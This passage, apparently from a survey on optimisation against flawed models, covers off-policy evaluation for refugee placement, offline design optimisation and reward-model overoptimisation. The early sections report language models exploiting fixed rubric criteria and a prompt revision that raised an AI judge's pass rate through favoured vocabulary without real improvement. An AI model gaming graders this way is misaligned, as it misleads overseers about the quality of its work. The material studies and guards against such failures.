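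The induced shift made this worse, because training made the shortcuts more common. Something similar happened in the protein tests, where a greedier search kept raising the predicted brightness while the evidence of improvement weakened. But GPT-4o mini had not learned to grade from the starting model's answers, so collecting more of those answers would not have corrected its grading. A reward model is more like the refugee models, because people's judgements of unusual answers could improve its fit where it is weak.

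The researchers also removed about half of the criteria at random at each training step, so that a shortcut would not earn the same reward every time. With this change, the average score that the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training was 57.4% rather than 50.4% in science, and 30.1% rather than 28.2% in medicine. This supports the idea that the model was exploiting a fixed set of criteria. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

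The stronger judge can be wrong too. Both judges used the same criteria, so neither would notice an important quality that the criteria left out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when several judges share an error. If each of *J* judges has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average judge's error is

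$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5. Averaging five judges reduces the standard deviation to 7.7, but adding more judges cannot bring it below 7.1. The judges share the error that averaging cannot remove, and training can exploit it.

Agreement among the judges cannot reveal such an error. If all of them give long answers 10 points too many, they produce the same scores as accurate judges would if long answers really were 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these two situations apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors can look like an error that all the other judges share.

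### Errors on common answers

An optimiser can also exploit a score's errors on answers that the starting model already gives often. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs an example with five possible outputs and two flawed scores:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
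| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A greatly overrates *d* and *e*, which are rare. Score B is nearly right except for *a*, which is worthless but makes up half of all outputs. A simple way to optimise either score is to draw several outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Because the example has only five outputs, the average results can be calculated exactly:

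| Outputs drawn | Average score A | True quality using A | Average score B | True quality using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With score A, quality more than doubles before it falls, much as in the rubric experiments. At first, choosing the highest score mostly replaces *a* and *b* with *c*, the best output. As the number of draws grows, *d* and then *e* appear often enough to be chosen instead. With score B, quality falls from the second draw on, because *a* was common from the start. Optimisation can therefore do harm even when data are not sparse.

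A good fit to the starting model's outputs makes the harm harder to foresee. On those outputs, score A has a typical error of 0.13 and gets the average quality almost exactly right. Score B has a typical error of 0.64 and estimates the average quality at 0.75 when it is 0.31. Anyone who checked the scores against true quality on a few dozen ordinary outputs would reject B but could easily accept A.

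The density ratio explains the difference. Output *a* already has a probability of 0.5, so optimisation can at most double it. Its error of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the average score before optimisation and 0.9 after. Output *e* has the same error but can become 200 times more common, so its contribution can grow from 0.0045 to 0.9. Limiting how far the optimised model may move from the starting one would therefore reduce the effect of the error on *e* more than that of the error on *a*.

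These are errors in the score itself, so drawing more outputs does not average them away. An error that is the same for every output would not affect which one is chosen because, as Wahi notes, adding a constant to the true quality leaves the ranking unchanged. The predicted gain would also be correct if the same score were used to value both the old and the new policy.

Wahi also describes a flawed score in a working system for identifying defects. An automatic search revised the system's written instructions, and an AI judge checked the reasons the system gave for its findings. One revision raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

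## Measuring the gain with observed outcomes

Weighted estimates, like those Smith and colleagues used for their coupon policies, avoid the outcome model's bias but can be very noisy. The noise depends mainly on the number of test cases and the number of possible decisions.

### Why the model's error cancels

For a given case, let *p* be the probability that the historical policy made the decision that the new policy recommends. The two decisions match with probability *p*, and the IPW term is then *y*/*p*. Otherwise the term is zero. Its average is therefore *p* × *Q\**/*p* = *Q\**, the true expected outcome.

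AIPW starts from the model's prediction, *Q\** + *R*. When the decisions match, the outcome minus the prediction averages −*R*, and the weight multiplies this by 1/*p*. A match has probability *p*, so the weight and the probability cancel:

$$\underbrace{Q^*+R}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{p\times\frac{-R}{p}}_{\text{average correction}}=Q^*$$

In the ridge regression example, the model predicts −5 in town A for someone with a score of −1, but the true value is −10. If 1% of such people went to A, each of them contributes a correction of about −5/0.01 = −500, and the other 99% contribute nothing. The average correction is −5, which brings the estimate to −10. This removes the spurious gain, even though the model still predicts −5.

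The cancellation fails if the analyst used the same outcomes to choose the policy. Suppose a coin toss sent each of 1,000 refugees to one of two towns, 34% found work, and the town had no effect on who found work. An analyst could write a policy that recommends the actual town for everyone who found work and the other town for everyone else. The IPW estimate of the employment rate under this policy would be 0.34/0.5 = 68%. The variant that divides by the sum of the weights would give 100%.

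The policy may still depend on the test cases' recorded characteristics. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) prove this for IPW in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. This dependence matters when towns have limited capacity, because the solver must see the whole group of arrivals before placing anyone.

### What breaks the cancellation

If the analyst uses a wrong probability *p̂* in place of *p*, the AIPW estimate for that case is off by

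$$R\left(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)$$

With a model error of 0.4, a true probability of 2% and an assumed one of 2.5%, the estimate is 0.08 too high. The two errors multiply, so there would be no bias if either the model or the probabilities were perfect. When both are doubtful, the choice of probabilities can change the estimate substantially. For one set of American placements, Bansak and colleagues estimated a gain of 11.3 points using each town's share of past placements, and 19.7 points using probabilities estimated from refugees' traits.

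Hidden confounding is worse, because a better model doesn't help. If officers had sent the most motivated refugees to Denver, the outcomes of the matched refugees would overstate Denver's effect, and AIPW would adjust the prediction towards that overstated effect.

A blind spot has no matches, so AIPW can't correct the model's prediction there. It returns the prediction with all of its error, as it would for the full dose in the dose example.

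### The price in precision

Suppose officers placed 1,000 test refugees by drawing lots among 43 towns. Whatever the new policy recommends, about 1,000/43 ≈ 23 of them will already have gone to the recommended town. With equal probabilities, the variant of IPW that divides by the sum of the weights is simply the employment rate among those 23 people. If 34% find work, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66}{23.3}}\approx0.19$$

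or 19 percentage points either way. Dividing by the number of cases instead makes it about 24 points, because the number of matches also varies by chance. The historical policy's own average has a margin of only 3 points, so subtracting it to get the gain adds little noise.

For a margin of 4 points, the number of matches has to be

$$\frac{1.96^2\times0.34\times0.66}{0.04^2}\approx539$$

which takes about 23,200 test cases. Even then, a true gain of 4 points would come out as statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 47,000 cases.

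| Test cases | Margin with 2 options | Margin with 10 options | Margin with 43 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Real towns differ in size, but this matters less than one might expect. If the new policy fills each town exactly as often as the old one did, and outcomes vary about equally everywhere, the variance formula that Bansak and colleagues use simplifies to σ²(*k* − 1)/*N*, where σ² is the variance of individual outcomes and *k* is the number of towns. Town size does not appear in it because a small town receives few recommendations but a match there has a very large weight, so the small town adds about as much noise as a large one.

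The reported interval can leave out this noise. With 1,000 test cases, a town that takes 0.5% of placements gets five recommendations and, on average, 0.025 matches. About 39 times in 40 it has no match, and the usual variance estimate then includes nothing from that town because it uses only matched cases.

AIPW reduces the noise by replacing outcomes with prediction errors. This helps more when outcomes are easier to predict. If refugees' true chances of finding work have a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect model explains only about a tenth of the variance in who finds work, and the margin falls from 19 points to about 18. For an outcome such as spending, where a model might explain 90% of the variance, the margin would fall by about two thirds.

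### Whether medium-sized data are the most dangerous

Bastani and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is greatest with "medium data". With very few records, models are visibly unstable and analysts distrust them. With a great many, weighted estimates are precise enough to show whether a predicted gain is real. In between, as with the refugee records, a model can look convincing while the weighted estimates are too noisy to show that it is wrong.

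The arithmetic supports this, but the number of records is a poor guide to where the middle lies. With two options, 1,000 test cases give the same precision as 21,500 cases with 43 options. The size of the claimed gain matters just as much. The boosted trees in the refugee simulation produced a false gain of around 20 percentage points, which a test with a margin of 19 points could barely contradict. The problem is partly how analysts divide their data, since testing on 4,000 of the simulation's 34,000 records would have cut the margin to under 10 points and still left 30,000 for fitting.

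A much larger example comes from a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text messages reminding them to get a flu vaccination, or to a control group. Bastani and colleagues (2025) fitted random forests to about 475,000 of these patients and used them to pick the most promising message for each of 203,429 others. The forests predicted a 20% rise in vaccinations. The IPW estimate was a 3.5% rise, which was not statistically significant.

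About 9,200 of the test patients (4.5%) had happened to receive the recommended message, which gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Since 25.6% of patients got vaccinated, a relative rise of 3.5% is also about 0.9 points, while the predicted rise is 5.1 points. The check was therefore precise enough to refute the prediction but slightly too noisy to confirm the real gain. Noise in the forests' predictions could explain most of the false gain. The highest of 23 independent errors averages about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so a standard deviation of under 3 points would be enough.

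Some analysts also report predicted gains from small datasets. Ahani and colleagues reported their 11-point predicted gain from fewer than 3,000 records. If staff had placed the 498 test refugees at random across the 20 offices, a weighted check would have had a margin of error of about 18 points. The medium-data claim therefore explains when a false gain goes unchallenged better than it explains when the bias is largest, and it assumes that analysts with little data are more cautious than some have been.

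### Choosing policies whose gains can be confirmed

An analyst who cannot get more data can choose a policy that is easier to check. Inference-aware policy optimisation, the method in the 2025 paper, balances a policy's predicted gain against its predicted z-score (the gain divided by its standard error). A z-score above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant.

The method uses policies that leave some decisions to chance. If the new policy gives a person each option with the same probability as the old one did, that person adds nothing to the estimated gain or its noise. With two options, the method starts from the historical probabilities and raises the probability of each person's predicted better option, at a rate proportional to the size of the predicted effect divided by the variance of its estimate. Stopping when the first person's probability reaches 0 or 1 gives the highest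 z-score. If the method continues until everyone's probability is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary optimised policy.

Suppose a shop tosses a coin for each of 2,000 customers to decide who gets an offer, and the offer raises everyone's spending by $2 on average. Half the customers are steady, with a standard deviation of $10 around their usual spending, and half are erratic, with a standard deviation of $50. The analyst subtracts each customer's usual spending before weighting, much as AIPW does.

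| Policy | Steady customers who get the offer | Erratic customers who get the offer | Gain per customer | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0.81 | 1.2 |
| Highest z-score | 100% | 52% | $0.52 | $0.16 | 3.2 |

The policy that is easy to confirm gives up almost half the gain. Erratic customers would respond to the offer as well as other customers, but many go without it only because their response is hard to measure.

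In the flu trial, the sacrifice was smaller for a policy significant at the 95% level. Its estimated gain was about the same as the ordinary optimum's, although it chose between messages at random for about half of the patients. A policy significant at the 99% level had half the gain and chose at random for every patient, among nine messages on average. Bastani and colleagues describe these two policies by their scores on the test records. If they also used those scores to pick the policies, the significance levels are overstated, because they had a whole range to pick from. For the same reason, they advise analysts to fix the trade-off in advance.

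A simulation of refugee placement with 9,455 test cases gives more reassuring evidence. The outcome model predicted very large gains whether or not placement could help. When placement could not help, none of the method's policies showed a statistically significant gain. When better matching could help a little, the ordinary optimum's gain was not significant, but the method found policies with similar gains that were significant at the 99% level.

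Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, start from an estimated value *V̂*(π) and a standard error *s*(π) for every policy, and choose the one with the highest lower bound:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\hat V(\pi)-k\,s(\pi)$$

They set *k* so that, with 95% probability, every policy's true value lies above its bound at the same time. The bound then holds for the chosen policy, whatever the reason for choosing it. The method needs no separate test set, but it needs a larger multiplier than a single policy fixed in advance would (about 3.2 in the next example, compared with 1.64).

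The example divides a budget among American programmes for adults over 25, using estimates of each programme's benefit per dollar of net public cost. The highest estimate is 1.39, for a package of support services, but its standard error is 1.11 and its lower bound is −2.14. The method puts 97% of the money into Medicaid for single adults, which has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. The lower bound for the whole budget rises to 1.04, while the estimated benefit falls by about 22 cents per dollar.

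The true loss may be smaller, because the highest estimate is often the most inflated. Chernozhukov and colleagues tested this in simulations that treat the estimates from three randomised trials as true. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the best policy, as a percentage of that policy's value.

| Outcome | Highest estimate, average shortfall | Highest bound, average shortfall | Highest estimate, shortfall exceeded 1 time in 20 | Highest bound, shortfall exceeded 1 time in 20 |
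|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Measles vaccinations per dollar | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Spending on preventive health | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Days worked under sobriety incentives | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The cautious rule did better on average in two cases and avoided the worst results in three. It did much worse on health spending, where the best policy also had the least precise estimate.

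These bounds hold only if the estimates centre on the true values and their errors are roughly normal. Weighted estimates from a randomised trial can meet both conditions, but predictions from a misspecified model do not. With 1,000 noisy records from the dose example, the fitted line would give a lower bound of about 95 for a dose whose true outcome is 0.

### Grouping similar decisions

With 1,000 test cases, merging 43 equally likely towns into ten equal groups would cut the margin from 19 points to about 9. Bansak and colleagues merged only the smallest American locations, and the estimated variance of their IPW and AIPW gains fell by 10% to 37%.

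The new policy then has to treat each group of towns as a single option. It recommends a group, and the town within it is chosen at random in the historical proportions. For example, a group might contain four towns that past refugees were sent to equally often, where a particular refugee's chances of finding work are 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The policy can give that refugee only the average chance of 40%, which is 10 points lower than in the best town. If an analyst recommends the best town but counts people sent to any of the four as matches, the estimate still reflects the average across all four.

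Grouping people works similarly. Requiring a policy to treat everyone in an age band alike leaves less room for exploiting errors, but the policy then misses any real differences within the band. In either case, an analyst who uses outcomes to choose the groups needs fresh outcomes to evaluate the policy.

### Experiments that randomise decisions

Companies often test a new targeting policy by randomly assigning each customer to either the old policy or the new one. *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) recommends randomising the marketing actions instead. The company then knows the probability that each customer received each action, and can use the same data to evaluate any policy, including one designed after the experiment.

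They also point out that two policies perform the same on customers for whom they recommend the same action. Leaving those customers' outcomes out of the comparison therefore reduces noise without affecting the difference between the policies. If the policies agree on 80% of customers and the two possible actions are equally likely, this cuts the margin of error by more than half.

Flexibility reduces precision when there are many actions. With ten equally likely actions, only a fifth of the customers on whom the policies disagree will have received the action either policy recommended, which exactly cancels the improvement in the example.

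For refugee placement the difference is larger. If a trial randomly assigned 1,000 refugees to the old or new policy, 500 each, the margin of error for the gain would be about 6 points, and about 2,200 refugees would narrow it to 4. Randomising over 43 towns takes more than ten times as many. A direct trial like the Swiss one is therefore much better for an agency with one serious candidate policy. Randomised decisions are more useful to an agency that expects to compare many policies over the years and has few options for each person.

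### Corrections for selection

Statisticians have also developed ways to correct the highest estimate for the bias that comes from selecting it. *Inference on Winners*, a 2024 paper by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, is a prominent example. Such methods calculate, for each possible true value, how large the winner's estimate would tend to be, given that it won. This removes the optimizer's curse without setting aside data for a separate test set.

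Bastani and colleagues' objection to bootstrap corrections applies to these methods too, because they generally assume that each estimate was unbiased before selection. AIPW estimates for a short list of policies can meet that assumption if the analyst knows the probabilities. But the dose example has no noise to correct for, so such a method would leave the false prediction unchanged.

Robust optimisation has a related weakness. Three papers in the survey of *Management Science* protected their policies by assuming the least favourable parameters within some distance of the fitted ones. This helps if some set of parameters in that range matches the true relationship. In the dose example, the true relationship turns down at 0.99, and a straight line can't do that whatever its slope.

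The Optimizer's Information Criterion of Iyengar and colleagues corrects the bias from scoring a decision rule on the data used to fit it. Suppose a shop chooses a stock level from 50 days of sales, and its cost each day is the squared gap between stock and demand. The level that minimises cost over those days is their average demand. If demand has a variance of 100, the cost of that choice averages 98 on the original days and 102 on new days. The criterion estimates this gap of 4 from the data and adds it to the cost on the original days. Unlike leave-one-out cross-validation, it does not solve the problem again for each held-out day.

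The correction relies on a known cost function and on independent samples of the uncertain quantity. One version of the criterion allows for a wrong assumption about the distribution of demand. Once the shop knows a day's demand, it can calculate what any stock level would have cost, including levels it never tried. But a refugee's record doesn't show what would have happened in the other 42 towns. If an analyst used an outcome model's predictions as the known cost function, the criterion would correct for sampling noise but not for the model's error.

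## Keeping optimisation where the data support the model

A better evaluation can show that a policy is bad, but the analyst still has to find a good one. Several methods are meant to help by making the optimiser rely less on predictions that few records support.

Suppose 1,000 past refugees of one type went to four towns, and each town now has room for everybody. The prediction for each town is the share of the refugees who went there who found work.

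| Town | Past placements | Found work | Prediction | Standard error (points) | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 240 | 40% | 2 | 40% |
| B | 280 | 126 | 45% | 3 | 45% |
| C | 100 | 52 | 52% | 5 | 50% |
| D | 20 | 12 | 60% | 11 | 40% |

Town D has the highest prediction because a few of its 20 refugees were lucky. Three cautious rules make different choices:

| Rule | Choice | Predicted employment | True employment |
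|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction | D | 60% | 40% |
| Highest prediction among towns with at least 200 past placements | B | 45% | 45% |
| Penalty for distance from past practice | A 33%, B 29%, C 25%, D 13% | 47% | 44% |
| Highest lower bound | C | 52% | 50% |

### Limits, penalties and lower bounds

A hard support limit removes every decision that has too few records. It works only if the model's predictions are accurate where records are plentiful. The threshold also matters, since a minimum of 50 placements would have allowed C, the best town. The analyst must count records for each combination of case and decision, as the example with French speakers showed.

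When decisions lie on a continuous scale, there may be no exact matches to count. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for optimising designs from past data, describes one substitute, in which the analyst trains a classifier to tell past designs from optimised ones and stops the search before the two become too easy to tell apart. The classifier measures how unusual a design is, not how wrong the model's prediction for it is.

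A distance penalty allows any decision that past practice sometimes made, but charges for moving towards the rare ones. The usual version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\hat Q\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's decisions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each decision a probability proportional to its past probability times exp(*Q̂*/β). With β at 0.08, D's share rises from 2% to 13%, a density ratio of 6.7 instead of 50.

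This helps if the model's worst errors concern decisions that were rare in the past. But the penalty depends on past shares, not on the number of records. With a hundred times as much data, D would have 2,000 past placements and a standard error of about 1 point, yet the penalty for choosing it would be the same. The rule also preserves poor past choices, since it still sends a third of the refugees to A, which has the lowest prediction.

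Jin and colleagues use a lower confidence bound as their pessimistic estimate. Subtracting two standard errors from each prediction gives about 36% for A, 39% for B, 42% for C and 38% for D, so C has the highest bound. Subtracting only one would still leave D ahead. For language models, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting rewards can fail where one trained on pessimistic estimates succeeds. The proof requires adequate data coverage, and the standard error has to reflect the whole error in the prediction.

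### Why a confidence interval can be narrow and wrong

The standard errors above are valid because each prediction uses only the outcomes of similar people in the same town. Most outcome models also use data from other people and towns, which makes their predictions more stable but introduces assumptions.

Suppose the model adds a score for each type of refugee to a bonus for each town. Town D received only 20 people of this type but 2,000 others, who did very well there. The model estimates D's bonus mainly from those 2,000, and this type's score mainly from the 980 people who went elsewhere. It again predicts 60% for this type in D, but now with a standard error of about 2 points, so the lower bound is 56% and D easily ranks first. The true chance is still 40%, because the jobs in D don't suit this type.

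The standard error does not reflect this mistake, because every refit would use the same assumption that D's bonus is equal for everyone. As in the dose example, more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

The 20 direct records provide only a weak check on the model's prediction. If eight of those people found work, their outcomes alone give a 95% range of roughly 19% to 61%, which just includes the prediction. An analyst could add a margin for misspecification to every standard error, but the data provide little basis for choosing its size.

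### Models that score unfamiliar designs low

Engineers who optimise proteins, materials or robots usually call the outcome model a surrogate. Kim and colleagues describe a 2021 method, often called COMs, that trains the surrogate to make pessimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs. The method starts from past designs and changes them in the direction that raises the surrogate's prediction fastest. It then refits the surrogate with a penalty on high predictions for the designs this search reaches.

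For this to improve the choice, the model must be flexible enough to lower its predictions for bad designs without also lowering them for good ones. The straight line in the dose example cannot do that. If the analyst adds α times the prediction at the full dose to the mean squared error, the fitted slope becomes

$$\hat\beta=99.5-1.5\,\alpha$$

With α at 33, the slope is 50. The prediction at the full dose falls from 99.5 to 50, but the line still rises, so the optimiser still picks the full dose. The prediction at half the dose falls to 25, although the true value is about 50.

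A flexible surrogate can also fail if the search moves past the designs covered in training. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that COMs penalises only the designs reached in the first few steps of a search, which are a small part of the unfamiliar region. According to Kim and colleagues, the method uses 50 steps to find designs to penalise and about as many in the final search, so a longer search could go beyond the penalised designs.

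Dao and colleagues instead prefer surrogates whose average prediction changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, uses the probability that this change is large. Adding the 2025 version to existing methods improved their results by up to 9.6%. The argument for the method assumes that the true function belongs to the model family, so that a small change in the parameters could turn the surrogate into the true function. That argument no longer holds when the model is misspecified. In the dose example, the average prediction is half the slope, so a given change in the slope has the same effect on every line, and the method would not favour any line over another.

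### Refitting near the search

Autofocusing, which Fannjiang and Listgarten proposed in 2020, aims to make the model more accurate in the region being searched. After each stage of the search, the analyst refits the model, weighting each record by the ratio of its density under the current search distribution to its density under the original data distribution. Disagreement-based regression has a similar aim but does not need these weights.

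The dose example shows what this can achieve. Suppose the search has reached the last hundredth of the range and the analyst refits a line, this time with a constant term, to the records there. Because the true benefit falls in a straight line over that stretch, the fit is perfect:

$$\hat Q(t)=10{,}000\,(1-t)$$

Within the stretch, this line is highest at the best dose, 0.99. But it also predicts a benefit of 10,000 at a dose of zero, so an optimiser that could search outside the stretch would choose zero. Refitting therefore works only if the search moves in small steps and the model is checked again at each one. A line forced through the origin would fail even within the stretch, because its refitted slope is 50 and the optimiser would still choose the full dose.

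Refitting also runs short of data quickly. Only about ten of 1,000 records lie in that last hundredth, and a blind spot has no records to reweight.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, prove that in some problems a model needs to be accurate only along the path that the optimiser takes. One result covers gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a design in the direction that lowers a cost fastest. Suppose the cost is convex (bowl-shaped), its slope is at most *G*, and the allowed designs are at most a distance *D* apart. If the model's slope is wrong by at most ζ at every design visited over *T* steps, the average of those designs costs at most

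$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T}+\zeta D$$

more than the best design. The first term shrinks as the search continues and the second does not.

In the dose example, the line's slope is wrong by only 1.5 up to the peak, and by about 10,100 beyond it. A search that stopped just before the peak would do well, but an analyst would need the true slopes to know where to stop. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their practical method builds artificial paths of improving designs from past records, and they say the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

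### What the benchmarks measure

That method uses a diffusion model, which generates new designs by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had the best average rank, 3.1 among 25 methods, on five tasks from Design-Bench, the most common test for such work. *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (2025) also reports a large lead for a diffusion method over 22 others. The diffusion method's average rank was about 1.4, compared with 13.0 for the best method that searched a surrogate.

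These results favour generating designs over maximising a surrogate's predictions, though each paper ranks its own method first. They are much weaker evidence about false gains, because the usual score is the best result among 128 proposed designs. A method can score well even if the other 127 are poor and its predictions for every design are far too high. Kim and colleagues also recommend reporting the median design's result, which would reveal some of these failures.

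The "true" scores are sometimes predictions too. In the superconductor task, a random forest fitted to measurements of 21,263 materials predicts the scores of new ones, so a proposed material could score well because of an error in the forest. The DNA tasks are more convincing, because researchers had already measured how strongly every possible sequence binds to a protein. A simulator scores the robot designs.

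### Fitting for the decision instead of the prediction

An optimiser uses predictions to compare options, so an analyst could train the model to rank them correctly. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) recommend training on pairs of past designs and penalising the model whenever it scores the worse one higher. Their version, which gives more weight to data that resemble good designs, outperformed twenty existing methods. They also argue that ranking is provably better than ordinary regression under certain conditions. However, they compare upper limits on the two methods' errors, which is suggestive but does not show which method's actual error is smaller.

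A model trained this way can improve the choice, but it can't predict the size of the gain, because doubling all its scores or adding 100 to them would leave every comparison unchanged.

Decision-focused fitting chooses the model's parameters to minimise the losses from the decisions they lead to. Suppose a shop loses $1 on each unsold item and $19 on each missed sale, and records demand every day. It should stock enough to meet demand on 95% of days. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100 items, the best stock level is 95 items, with an average loss of $47.50 a day.

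The analyst wrongly assumes an exponential distribution, in which low demand is common and very high demand is possible. Ordinary fitting gets the mean right, at 50, but the assumed shape leads to a stock of 150 and a cost of about $100 a day. Decision-focused fitting tries different means and keeps the one whose stock level would have cost least on the recorded days. The result is a mean of 32, which is a bad estimate of demand but leads to a stock of 95.

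Now suppose demand really is exponential with a mean of 50, so the right stock level is 150. With 100 days of records, the estimated stock level has a standard error of about 15 under ordinary fitting and 22 under decision-focused fitting, which depends mostly on the few busiest days. These errors add an average of about $2.20 a day to costs under ordinary fitting and $4.80 under decision-focused fitting.

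Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, prove a general version of this trade-off for large samples. They also consider using no model at all and choosing the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. (In the shop example this gives the same stock as decision-focused fitting, because adjusting the mean can produce any stock level.)

| Misspecification compared with sampling noise | Ordinary fitting | Decision-focused fitting | No model |
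|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Best | Middle | Worst |
| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Severe | Worst | Middle | Best |

In the middle row, ordinary fitting has the most bias and the least noise, and using no model has the reverse. The direction of the misspecification matters as well as its size, because some errors in the assumed distribution barely affect the decision.

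Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for limited samples. When the model is clearly wrong, decision-focused fitting is less likely than ordinary fitting to lead to a poor decision, but ordinary fitting is better at avoiding very large losses when the model is nearly right.

Both papers assume a known cost function, as the Optimizer's Information Criterion does, so their methods do not apply directly to refugee records. An analyst could instead fit a placement model to maximise an IPW estimate, but this would bring back the noise in that estimate, and the analyst would need fresh outcomes to evaluate the chosen policy. Decision-focused fitting also requires at least one model in the family to lead to a good decision. For example, every rising line through the origin leads to the full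 dose, whatever its slope.

### How far to optimise a language model

Developers often limit how far training may move a language model from its starting version by capping the KL divergence between the two at a budget *K*. Aouad and colleagues ask how *K* should depend on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Each comparison records which of two answers a person preferred.

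In their theoretical model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with *M* comes from counting the answers that the data cover. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can at best find the highest of those 2*pM* draws. The highest of *n* normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log *n*) above average. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should be roughly log(*pM*).

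More data therefore raise the ceiling slowly. If *p* is 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it from 4.2σ to 4.7σ.

In their experiments, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its judgements of up to 300,000 pairs of answers. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew up to 8,192 answers, picked the one that the small model scored highest, and recorded the large model's score for it. The number of draws that gave the best average result grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log *M*. This curve explained 97–99% of the variance when the judgements had no noise and about 95–96% when they did. A curve proportional to log *M* fitted almost as well, but one proportional to *M* fitted badly.

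This supports the claim about how much data can help, but it does not test the budget rule, and nobody knows *p* for a real dataset. The theory also assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. With such a model, exceeding the budget neither helps nor harms. A misspecified reward model can make the answers worse, as happened in the rubric experiments.

A limit on divergence also controls rare answers only loosely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the divergence, although the density ratio is 10,000. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, this small increase in divergence raises the average score by 10.

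Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse how such errors affect best-of-*N* selection, the method in Wahi's example. Let *q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile *u*, so that *u* = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of answers. The quality of the selected answer averages

$$V_N=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As *N* grows, the weight *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup> concentrates near *u* = 1. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. If true quality falls at the very highest scores, increasing *N* eventually makes the selected answer worse on average, even if the scores rank most answers well.

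If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring answer keeps getting better as more answers are drawn. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores are almost unrelated to quality, and the highest-scoring answer is eventually no better than a random one. If bad answers have larger errors than good ones, the highest-scoring answer can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normally distributed.

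Gui and colleagues propose that developers use answers whose correctness is known to test whether the highest-scored ones are correct more often than average. They tried this on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers was correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, picking the highest-scored answer worked best with two draws, and by 32 draws accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, picking from even two draws lowered accuracy, and the losses were 8 to 17 points.

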